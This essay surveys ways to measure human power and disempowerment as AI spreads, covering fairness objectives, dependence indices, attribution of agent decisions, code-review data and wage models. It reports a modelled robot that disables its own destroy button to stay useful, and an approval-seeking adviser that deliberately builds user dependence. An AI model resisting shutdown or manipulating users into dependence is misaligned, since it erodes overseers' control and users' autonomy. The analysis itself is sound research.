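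Heitzig and Potham give each person a score of −2^(−ξ*W*) and add the scores. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. At ξ = 1, two people with one bit each score −½, for a total of −1. If an AI system (a "robot" in the paper) takes away one person's last choice, that person's score falls to −1. The total then stays below −1 however many options the other person gains, so the robot has no reason to do it.

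That protection holds against gains to only one other person. With three people at one bit each, the total is −1.5. If one person loses their last choice and the other two get eight options each, the total improves to −1.25. A corollary in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives the general rule that gains to *k* other people cannot make up for the loss if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others requires a ξ of about 20, and at that setting a person with one bit less than their neighbour counts about a million times as much. Heitzig and Potham concede that such a strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but defend it by arguing that individuals have certain minimal rights.

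The objective does not include the robot's own power. Heitzig and Potham note that while increasing a person's power, the robot might gain even more for itself, for instance by doing research whose findings only it can understand. A footnote to the later paper calls it debatable whether that is a problem if people gain power too. The choice between absolute and relative measures depends on the same question.

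In one model, a robot that can disable its own off switches will usually leave its pause button working but disable the button that would permanently destroy it, because people could do less without its help. The robot's objective thus increases people's power-to by removing some of their power-over. The robot weighs the options the destroy button gives a person against the help that person would lose, and it puts no special value on people's ability to get rid of it.

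The objective also undercounts what people can do together. The robot works out each person's chances by averaging over what everyone else might want, so it assigns each of a million voters almost no power over a law they could jointly repeal. Heitzig and Potham mention, again in a footnote, that one could instead define power for groups and build the total from that. Without such a change, a robot following this objective could dismantle an electorate while barely lowering its score.

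### An index of disempowerment

Oberman's index quantifies what a person loses, using the case of an AI system that can only give advice. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone.

His model gives each user an influence coefficient ε, the fraction of the time that the user does what the adviser recommends instead of what they would have done anyway. Messages that build dependence raise ε, and it may fade with disuse. The index at time *t* is

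Dis = *V*(alone, at the start) − the expected value of *V*(now, with the adviser)

The term *V*(alone, at the start) is the value the person could have secured from their starting position without an adviser. The other term is the value of the position they have reached, including whatever the adviser still does for or against them. The index measures both by the person's original aims, so it doesn't account for the adviser changing what the person wants.

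Oberman splits the index into three parts. Displacement is the value lost because past advice has already moved the person into a worse position. The channel term is the further loss if the adviser, at its present level of influence, gave the worst possible advice from now on. Oberman then subtracts the benevolence credit, which is how much better the actual advice is than the worst. If the adviser helps enough, the index is negative, which means the person has gained.

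In the simplest case, a person chooses every round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and would always choose the hard task without advice. The adviser recommends the easy one, so the person's average value is 1 − ε and the loss is exactly ε. The adviser seeks only the person's approval, which rises as ε rises. A dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in each later round, and the adviser discounts the future by 5% a round. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gain from sending such a message at the start is 0.097, so the adviser doesn't send it. In a session of 16 rounds, the gain is 0.102, so it does. If the relationship had no end, the adviser would keep building dependence for 64 rounds and leave the person with a loss of 47%.

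The exact threshold depends on numbers that Oberman picked for illustration, and the model leaves out users who treat advice as evidence and make a better plan of their own. The model is more useful for explaining why the same adviser, with the same objective, can be harmless in short sessions and harmful in long ones, whatever a test at launch might find.

### Which baseline?

Oberman measures a person's loss against a baseline fixed when the adviser arrives. He lists as a limitation that the model doesn't track how people's unaided abilities may decline with disuse. Updating the baseline as those abilities declined would be worse, because the more a person forgot, the less they would appear to have lost.

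Suppose the driver could find 8 destinations (3 bits) on her own when she got the assistant. Five years later she can reach 16 (4 bits) with its help, but only 4 (2 bits) without it. Had she never used it, she would by now have learned 32 (5 bits). With the assistant, she has one bit more than she had at the start and two more than she would have if someone took it away today, but one fewer than if she had never used it. If she counts only what she could reach with no help from the company that runs the assistant, she has one bit fewer than at the start.

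The maker of an AI assistant would probably prefer to compare what a user can do with the assistant to what she could do today without it. That comparison makes the assistant look best when she has become most dependent on it.

Today's abilities are a useful baseline because researchers can measure them. Heitzig and Potham consider requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting level, though they warn that this may be impossible to satisfy. However, comparing against today's abilities means attributing to AI both improvements that would have happened anyway and unrelated declines. A world without AI is a better comparison for finding out what AI caused, but nobody can observe that world, and estimates of it become more speculative every year.

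The measured loss also depends on the date from which we judge it. Suppose advice has a 1% chance each round of steering someone into a permanently worthless position, and they discount the future by 5% a round. Judged from the first day, they lose 16% of the value of their prospects. After 300 rounds, the expected loss on the index is 95%, because by then they are almost certainly in the worthless position. Oberman proves a general version of this result: a cap on the adviser's influence limits the loss as judged from the first day, but displacement can still grow to its maximum.

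In the report's first example, people went from directing 90 units of output to directing 200, a gain measured only against the starting year. Suppose that without AI, output would have grown from 100 units at 2% a year, with people directing all of it. If the change took 10 years, they would otherwise have directed 122 units, so they are better off with 200. If it took 40 years, they would otherwise have directed 221, so they are worse off. The break-even point is about 35 years.

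## Whose influence counts when an agent acts for someone

In the worked example, people direct 200 of the 2,000 units of output, meaning that a human decides how each of those 200 is used. That definition works while people make their own decisions, but it becomes unclear when AI agents spend units on their owners' behalf. If a woman asks her agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday and the agent picks the airline, did she or the agent direct that money? A relative measure needs a rule for crediting such decisions, and changing the rule can move the human share as much as a real loss of influence would.

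A good rule for attributing influence would depend on whether the agent carried out its user's wishes, shaped those wishes, or pursued its own goals, but logs rarely record this.

### One log, six human shares

Suppose a shop's log lists 100 purchases. The owner made 20 herself, and her AI agents made the other 80. In 50 of the 80, the agents bought things she already wanted. In another 20, they bought things she wanted only because the agents had been recommending them to her for weeks. In the remaining 10, they bought computing time for a purpose of their own.

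The owner read 15 of the agents' 80 orders before they went out. In 50 cases the agents bought what she already wanted, but in 20 of those they would have bought the same thing even if she had wanted something else, because their developer had set a default supplier.

| A purchase counts as human if... | Purchases counted | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| the owner made it | 20 | 20% |
| she made it, or read the order before it went out | 35 | 35% |
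| she made it, or the agents followed a wish she already had and would have followed a different one | 50 | 50% |
| she made it, or it matched a wish she already had | 70 | 70% |
| she wanted it when the order went out | 90 | 90% |
| she made it, or the agents made it on her behalf | 100 | 100% |

The 20% and 100% rules are the easiest to apply because they need only the log. The 100% rule resembles the way the law treats an employee who orders stock, where the shop has to pay. That makes sense for deciding who pays, but it credits the owner with computing time she never wanted. The 20% rule gives her the same small share of the credit whether the agent bought exactly what she asked for or ignored her.

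The 70% and 90% rules differ on whether to count wishes that the agents shaped. Leaving all of these out seems too strict, because good advisers also change what people want. Oberman's influence coefficient has the same limitation, since it measures how often a user follows the adviser, not whether the advice was good. To draw the line, we would need to know whether the owner would still endorse her new preference if she learned how she came to have it.

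The total is also partly arbitrary. If the agents logged each order as ten separate steps, the log would have 820 entries, and the owner's share under the strictest rule would be 2.4%. Counting entries gives each one the same weight, even though one of her 20 decisions might have been to hire the agents.

### Power and luck

The 20 purchases that separate the 50% rule from the 70% rule illustrate a distinction that the political philosopher Brian Barry drew in his 1980 article "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" Barry defined success as the probability of getting the outcome you want. He divided it into luck, which is the probability that you would have got that outcome without trying, and decisiveness, which is the rest. Only decisiveness reflects power. In those 20 purchases the owner got what she wanted every time without affecting any of the outcomes, much as Luxembourg was often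 on the winning side in the Council of Ministers without ever affecting the result of a vote.

Being lucky can be better than being powerful. Someone whose neighbours share her tastes gets the restaurants she likes without any effort, while a more powerful person in a town with different tastes has to work to get each one. But the lucky person depends on her neighbours' tastes staying the same.

An AI agent can satisfy its user because it follows her wishes or because its developer's wishes happen to coincide with hers. We can't tell which from satisfactory results alone. We would have to see what the agent does when the user and the developer want different things.

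### Davidson's case for handing over decisions

Tom Davidson, a researcher who writes about AI and the concentration of power, criticises Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) for seeming to assume, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that handing decisions to AI is bad. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he notes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI, meaning one that serves the interests of the people it acts for, could do better in all these respects and "increase our effective control of the situation", so refusing to hand decisions over might be a grave mistake. He thinks it would be reasonable to see human decision-making as inefficient in a world with such AI, and compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

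Barry's terms help to show how this could be true. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options and can't always tell which one serves her aims. Choosing alone, she gets it right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An aligned agent that knows her aims gets it right 90% of the time. If the agent chooses for her, her success rises from 60% to 90%, and her decisiveness, the margin over a coin toss, rises from 10 percentage points to 40. Her aims then have four times as much effect on what happens, even though her share falls from 100% to zero under the rule that credits whoever made the decision.

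If the agent instead ignores her aims and follows its developer's, which match hers 90% of the time, her success is still 90%, but entirely by luck. Davidson writes that what matters is whether decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. Both agents meet that standard equally well, but only the first gives her any control.

He does have reasons to expect the better kind of agent. He thinks people can push for decisions that benefit them if they own wealth, hold formal positions in the state and have truthful AI systems explaining where their interests lie. He also thinks giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests could fix many problems of oversight. He is much more worried about cases where alignment fails.

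### Whether people can take decisions back

In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit questions why formal power would keep translating into real power. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from customs bodies going back to about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies collected and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he now has little say in what they collect or how it is spent. If we credited every decision to the person in whose name an agent acts, the King would have a 100% share of the influence over British tax policy.

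Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. This makes royal history a poor analogy for a gradual loss of power to AI, but it doesn't justify the 100% rule, which would give the King the same score however his predecessors lost control.

Kulveit also asks whom the AI systems would be aligned to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, he expects officials to rubber-stamp their decisions. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. The human share of influence could then stay at 100% under most of the shop's rules while nearly every human lost influence, so it matters whether a measure tracks the influence of people as a group or of particular persons.

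Davidson replied by asking what would align government systems to the state rather than to the officials in charge, and why those officials wouldn't see the problem coming and adjust the systems' goals. His reply assumes that they could still make the adjustment. The objection that people no longer have control if they cannot withdraw it concerns this assumption. If a person controls an agent, it follows her wishes as they change, and she may come to want it stopped or replaced. An agent that would carry on regardless follows only some of her wishes, and it would be luck if she never had any others.

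As a general principle this is a little too strong, because people sometimes exercise control by giving it up. A grandmother who puts money into a trust that she can't revoke gets the guarantee she wants that she won't spend it later. Davidson gives a much larger example while trying to build the best argument for Kulveit's side. Rival states might be able to make strong commitments to each other only by handing full military power to AI, which they would be wary of doing. An irrevocable handover might then secure a peace that a revocable one could not.

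A grandmother who sets up a family trust makes one decision, and her grandchildren make none. The trustees choose the investments over the next fifty years, so a log that credited the family with each trade would overstate its influence. Similarly, a generation that permanently hands decisions to AI systems could claim credit for the handover, but its descendants could not claim credit for the decisions that followed.

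The ability to withdraw also comes in degrees. Suppose the shop owner can cancel her agents at any time but could place only 30 of their 80 orders herself. She formally keeps control, but she would lose 50 orders by using it. Rivalry makes withdrawing harder still. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested in the comments that leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards, and that each such deal would put pressure on competitors to make one too. Davidson expects people to coordinate against this, partly because a slow process gives them time to see it and respond. Time helps only if people can still dismiss the agents without losing too much when the problem becomes visible, and neither side offers evidence on how that loss would change as dependence grows. It is a separate question whether an agent that could override its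 user but never does so already dominates her.

### What conversations with Claude reveal

It is hard to tell from a log when an agent has shaped a user's wishes, because the user really does want the result by the time of the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) looks for such cases in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentic to their values, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project in a forest might wrongly believe that the land is scrub, adopt priorities under pressure from an assistant, or send an AI-written comment that misstates their view.

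Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compared this potential to a doctor's position. A doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands, but whether this disempowers the patient depends on how the doctor uses that control.

The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations and those with malicious users. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for its potential to do each of three things: distort the user's view of reality, distort their value judgments, and take over actions that express their values. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing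 regret over a message that the AI had drafted.

The most common severe type was potential for distorting reality, found in 0.076% of conversations. The other two types each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At the researchers' illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day. Signs that a user's view of reality had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048% of the sample (about 720 conversations), and signs of distorted action in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgment.

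Rates varied greatly by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among people who ask an assistant for marriage advice.

The figures come from Anthropic's data and models, and the paper lists its first two authors as Anthropic staff. The researchers checked the ratings against human labels, and over 95% were within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it accepts a severe rating for a conversation that humans rated moderate. The severe rates are therefore less certain than their narrow statistical margins suggest. The reported rates of actual harm are probably too low, since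 people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

The study deliberately measures outcomes, not capacities. It does not count losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS as disempowerment. By the same standard, Oberman's driver would not be disempowered by forgetting her routes, as long as she still went where she wanted.

In a separate analysis of conversations on which users left feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A rule that credits people with whatever they approve would therefore credit them especially often in the conversations where the assistant may have shaped their wishes. The share of these conversations in the feedback data also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say whether the models, the users or the users'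 trust in AI changed.

### The human share of a company's code

Software is a good place to test the rules on real decisions, because development platforms record who made each change and who reviewed it. It is also where companies most often publish an AI share. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said AI generated about 30% of the company's code, and in January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put Anthropic's share at 70% to 90% (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later said that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. These company figures are self-reported. An outside study in *Science*, also cited by Fortune, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub.

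These shares are calculated by the strictest rule, which credits whoever typed the code. But HotHardware describes Anthropic's engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, and some of the code Claude types must be exactly what they asked for.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives far more detail on one mid-sized software firm, whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The firm counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can inspect before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

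Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute only part of this to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same months, is a 1.46-fold increase. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. By the end of the period, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

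The firm's total volume grew 3.1 times, so we can calculate both a relative and an absolute measure under each rule. In the table, we set pull requests in early 2025 at 100 and assume that the review rates start from the same period.

| A change counts as human if... | Human share, early 2025 | Human share, April 2026 | Changes counted, early 2025 | Changes counted, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
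| a developer submitted it | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| another person reviewed it in any way | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| another person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| the firm did not label it AI-authored | nearly 100% | about 10% | nearly 100 | about 31 |

The human share of this log in April 2026 was between 10% and 100%, depending on the rule for counting an agent's actions as a person's. The rule also matters for absolute measures. People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before and commented on about two thirds more, but the number of changes they wrote without the AI label fell by more than two thirds. The number of changes that no person other than the submitter reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

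The pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had to handle about twice as many changes. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

The firm's results did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they allow that this measure could miss defects and long-term maintenance problems. But steady results are not enough to establish whether the reviewers still made a difference, and neither is a silent approval, which may follow an hour's careful reading or a glance at the title.

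The firm decided which changes to label as AI-authored, so the bottom row of the table is partly self-reported. The review and output figures come from records that the researchers analysed without the firm's involvement. The firm adopted AI tools enthusiastically and set no limits on spending for them, and He and colleagues regard the effects there as an upper bound.

Many AI-written changes to open-source projects also have no recorded human check. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI received no outside review or comment. These figures may understate human oversight because a maintainer can read a change without leaving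 a record, while approvals without comments may overstate it.

The measured rate of human review also depends on which projects are sampled. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Among the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In a fixed set of active projects, the share fell only to about 40%, so some of the apparent decline came from changes in the mix of projects.

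### From more code to more software

Absolute measures have a similar problem, because developers can produce far more code without producing much more that anyone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through Microsoft's records of their AI use and their public activity on the site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

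Developers who used all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved bundles of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Whether developers have become much more capable, slightly more capable or no more capable depends on whether we count commits, releases or use. For most purposes, the later of these stages are closer to what a developer is trying to achieve.

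Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. The higher this number, the more easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

A simple formula shows what 0.25 implies. Let *A* be AI output at one stage and *H* human effort at the next, with equal weights and both starting at 1:

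output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Output starts at 1. If *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. If *A* grew without limit, output would rise by only 26%. An extra 1% of human effort adds 0.5% to output at the start and about 0.96% once *A* reaches 2.8.

While the human share of all activity shrinks, each additional unit of human effort has nearly twice as much effect on the result. People have lost most of their share under the typing rule, but they have gained influence if it is measured by their effect on output. Reviewers who can hold up a release have a great deal of influence over it.

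That influence lasts only while people handle the stage that limits output. He and colleagues' firm dealt with its review bottleneck mainly by moving review to AI. Anthropic reports that human review has become its constraint too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but HotHardware reports that the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These are self-assessments too, though a company selling AI would have little reason to understate its usefulness.

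### The metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to detect and measure disempowerment in the economy, culture and politics. Their economic measures include AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people, how common and deep relationships between people and AI are, and how AI systems influence their users. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in lawmaking, courts and security services.

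Most of these are relative measures that credit whoever did the work, so the results can depend heavily on definitions. In the software figures, the firm labelled about 90% of its changes "made primarily by AI systems", but the AI share is much lower if a human review is enough to count a change as human. "Unsupervised" is also ambiguous, since an auditor could count a silent approval as supervision or ignore it. The separate category for AI income needs a rule for what belongs in it, because ordinary accounts credit what the shop's agents earn to the shop's owner.

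The proposal to monitor how AI systems influence their users comes closest to detecting wishes that an agent has shaped. *Who's in Charge?* is an early example of what such monitoring might look like. The study required access to private conversations, which only the company running the assistant could easily provide.

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. One of their political indicators, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes, suggests an approach. It depends on whether policy would change if voters wanted something else, which is Barry's test for decisiveness. A software firm could run a similar test by giving reviewers enough time to study a random sample of silently approved changes and counting how many they would now reject. If they rejected almost none, either the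 AI's work was good or the reviewers could no longer spot its faults. The firm could find out which by planting known faults in the sample.

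## When people get richer as their share falls, and when they do not

In the software firm, people's share of the work fell, but each extra unit of their effort counted for more because they still handled the stage that limited output. In models of full automation, AI can handle that stage too. These models usually track the labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it has been around 60% in the United States for over a century. In the standard models, the labour share eventually falls towards zero, yet people can still end up richer than before.

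### Automation and wages, step by step

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model all work as small tasks of differing complexity. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when machines can do every task that people can. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

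With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their production function simplifies to

output = 0.5 / (*F*²/*K* + (1 − *F*)²/*L*)

*F* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* is capital (machines, computers and factories) and *L* is labour, which stays at 1. The formula holds as long as people do only the tasks that machines can't. The simulations start with *F* at 61% and *K* at 4.6, which gives a labour share of 66%. The table shows the results when automation advances first and capital grows later.

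| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 82% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 100% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 100% | 99 | 50 | 0.50 | 1% |

Between the first two rows, output rises by 31% and the wage falls by almost two thirds. The wage falls because automation has crowded people into so few tasks that their labour is no longer scarce. From then on, some of them would have to compete with machines, so a worker earns only the 0.5 that one unit of capital earns. Output becomes 0.5 × (*K* + *L*), and automating the remaining tasks has no further effect. As capital grows, output climbs but the wage does not, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. A household that owns the capital is 23 times richer in the last row than in the first. Korinek and Suh assume that one representative household owns everything,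 so in their model the gains always reach the people whose wages fell.

Growth in capital, by contrast, pushes wages up. If capital doubled while *F* stayed at 61%, the wage would rise from 1.40 to 2.04, because more machines would make the human tasks scarcer. Wages therefore depend on whether automation outpaces capital growth, which in the long run depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity.

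If task complexity has a limit, machines reach it in finite time and wages end at 0.5 however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after five. In the five-year case wages collapse after about three years, and in both cases the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. If complexity has no limit, some work always remains for people, and the outcome depends on the speed of automation. When the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. With these parameters, wages grow fastest when that fraction shrinks by 9% a year, and they collapse to 0.5 when it shrinks by more than 18% a year.

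Between 9% and 18%, wages rise forever while the labour share falls towards zero. At 13%, for instance, wages grow by 10% a year and output by 18%. Korinek and Suh's proposition gives a labour share of one for this range, but that must be a slip, because wages that always grow more slowly than output shrink towards zero as a share of it.

Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the chart of collapsing wages in *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on the 20-year scenario. She hoped that people might escape that collapse by taking on ever more complex tasks, but came to accept the objection that high human wages give firms a reason to automate whatever people are doing, so automation may speed up as wages rise.

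People could also reserve some jobs for themselves, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh calculate what a government would do if it wanted wages to grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it would leave automation alone until about year 14 and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually give up almost 100% of its potential output. If people own the machines, this policy would protect their labour share but leave them much poorer than they could have been.

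### Wages at the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He assumes that a finite amount of computing will eventually be enough to do any kind of work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Suppose the computing needed to do an hour of a translator's work could otherwise produce £30 worth of something else. A client won't pay her much more than £30, because computing could do the job at that price. But hiring her frees up £30 worth of computing, so she is still worth hiring for £30. AGI therefore limits what she can earn, but it does not make her work worthless.

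For the whole economy, once computing does all the work that growth depends on, output becomes

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the stock of computing, *H* is human labour measured by the computing it would take to replace it, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Let *A* be 1 and *H* be 100. When *Q* is also 100, people earn half of all income. When *Q* reaches 9,900, they earn 1% of it, and their total pay is 100 in both cases. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computing could in the very long run reach 10⁵⁴. On those figures the labour share would end below one part in 10²⁶, though that describes something close to a physical limit and says little about this century.

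Some work, such as hospitality and live performance, may stay with people. Restrepo calls this work supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it. The ceiling still limits pay for it, because people keep the work only while they charge less than the computing needed to do it would cost.

Restrepo also argues that total wages after AGI will be at least as high as before it. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as they did before. They would earn what they used to earn. In a competitive economy no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already add at least that much to output outside the zone. Competitive wages equal what workers add to output, so their wages must be at least as high as before.

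Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, find the benefit to workers "much less assured". One of their reasons is that Restrepo compares full automation with none at all, while today's economy is already partly automated. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 0.5 with either no automation or full automation, so Restrepo's result holds. But the wage is 1.40 in the partly automated economy where their simulations begin. Full automation may therefore push wages far below today's level and still leave workers no worse off than they would be with no automation.

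The argument also depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce resources. If production also requires land or minerals, the people in the zone would have to buy them at prices the AGI economy sets. Korinek and Suh add such a resource to their model and give it a 10% share of output. Even with unlimited task complexity, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

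### Income from owning the machines

The labour share is only one part of the human share of income. If people own every machine, the human share is 100% even when nobody earns a wage. The human share falls only if income goes to AI systems that own resources themselves, or if we credit an AI system with the income it directs.

Suppose the 90 units that people directed in the earlier example came from 60 in wages and 30 from capital, and the later 200 units come from 40 in wages and 160 from capital. People together have more than twice what they had, but those who live only on wages have lost a third of their income. Labour's share of the whole economy has fallen from 60% to 2%, and what a person has now depends mostly on what they owned when the change began, or on what others give them.

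Workers' wages can also diverge. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in the complexity of the tasks they can do, a shrinking group at the top may earn wages that rise without limit while everyone else's fall to the return on capital. The average wage in such an economy could rise for years while most workers' wages fell.

Restrepo's two suggested remedies are to redistribute the gains through a universal income, or to treat computing as a public resource, like land, and share the returns. Either would let people without capital gain from growth, as long as the law keeps giving them a claim on it and that claim grows about as fast as other owners' wealth.

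### Goods that only people can provide

All this assumes that buyers don't care who does the work. But a concert by human musicians needs human musicians, however well robots can play. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the economist Philip Trammell shows how even a mild taste for such goods could hold the labour share up. He supposes that a person's utility is

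*u* = 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

where *K* is the machine-made goods and *L* the human-made goods that the person consumes. Machine-made goods can provide ten units of utility, human-made ones only one. But the machine-made supply grows, and each doubling eventually adds very little. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth to buyers, the labour share is 9% when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. Nobody in this world needs human labour, yet almost all spending goes on it.

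The economist Alex Imas thinks something like this will happen. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that workers will move from commodity production into a "relational sector", where the human who provides a good or service is part of its value. He compares this to the earlier move of 40% of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices.

Trammell still expects the labour share to approach zero. One reason is that other things besides human work will be scarce, such as beaches, minerals and patented products. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP, about as much as all arts, entertainment and recreation. Another is that enjoying the human touch takes time. A person who prefers a driverless taxi wouldn't take a ride with a human driver even if it were free, and as machine-made experiences improve, people will give up more by spending an evening on a human-made one.

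He argues that new products can keep a scarce good from taking a growing share of income. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would eventually earn nearly all income, because people would tire of extra horses, cheese and yurts. But people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still earn almost none of it. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20%, although its maker could limit the supply and nobody else could sell it. AI systems that can design new goods should speed up this process.

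The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a human-made good. If only performers count, the category is tiny. If it includes teaching, nursing and waiting at tables, the historical record is much more favourable to labour, but until recently only humans could do that work, so the record can't show how much of the demand was for a human as such. Trammell grants that machines may never hold an audience the way a great footballer does. He also allows that the labour share could settle at a few per cent, or go only to a handful of stars, which for most workers would be little better than zero. He thinks wages may well rise as the labour share falls.

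How much people earn depends on who is buying as well as on what they sell. In the 2,000-unit world, people direct 200 units. Even if they spent all of it on one another's concerts, lessons and massages, they would earn only 10% of the total. Their share could be higher only if AI systems also paid for services because people provided them.

### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett thought people could still be comfortable with under 1% of the world's income, but he is much less hopeful about wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he estimates that the chance of wages falling too low to keep a person alive is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

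Barnett starts from a standard production function, *Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ, where *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is technology. An AGI that can replace any worker adds to *L*. If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.4, and AI multiplies the labour supply by ten before anyone can build more railways, factories and power lines, output rises fourfold. But the wage, which equals the output one more worker adds, falls by 60%. Barnett thinks a version of this is plausible because the world's supply of computing doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

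Capital can catch up later, and AI could speed up both construction and invention, so Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years after AGI. He is pessimistic about the long run because some resources, such as land, are fixed. Suppose land has an exponent of 0.1 in the production function and capital 0.3. If labour and capital both grow tenfold on the same land, the wage falls by 21% unless technology improves by 26%. Technology can offset the fall for a while but not forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

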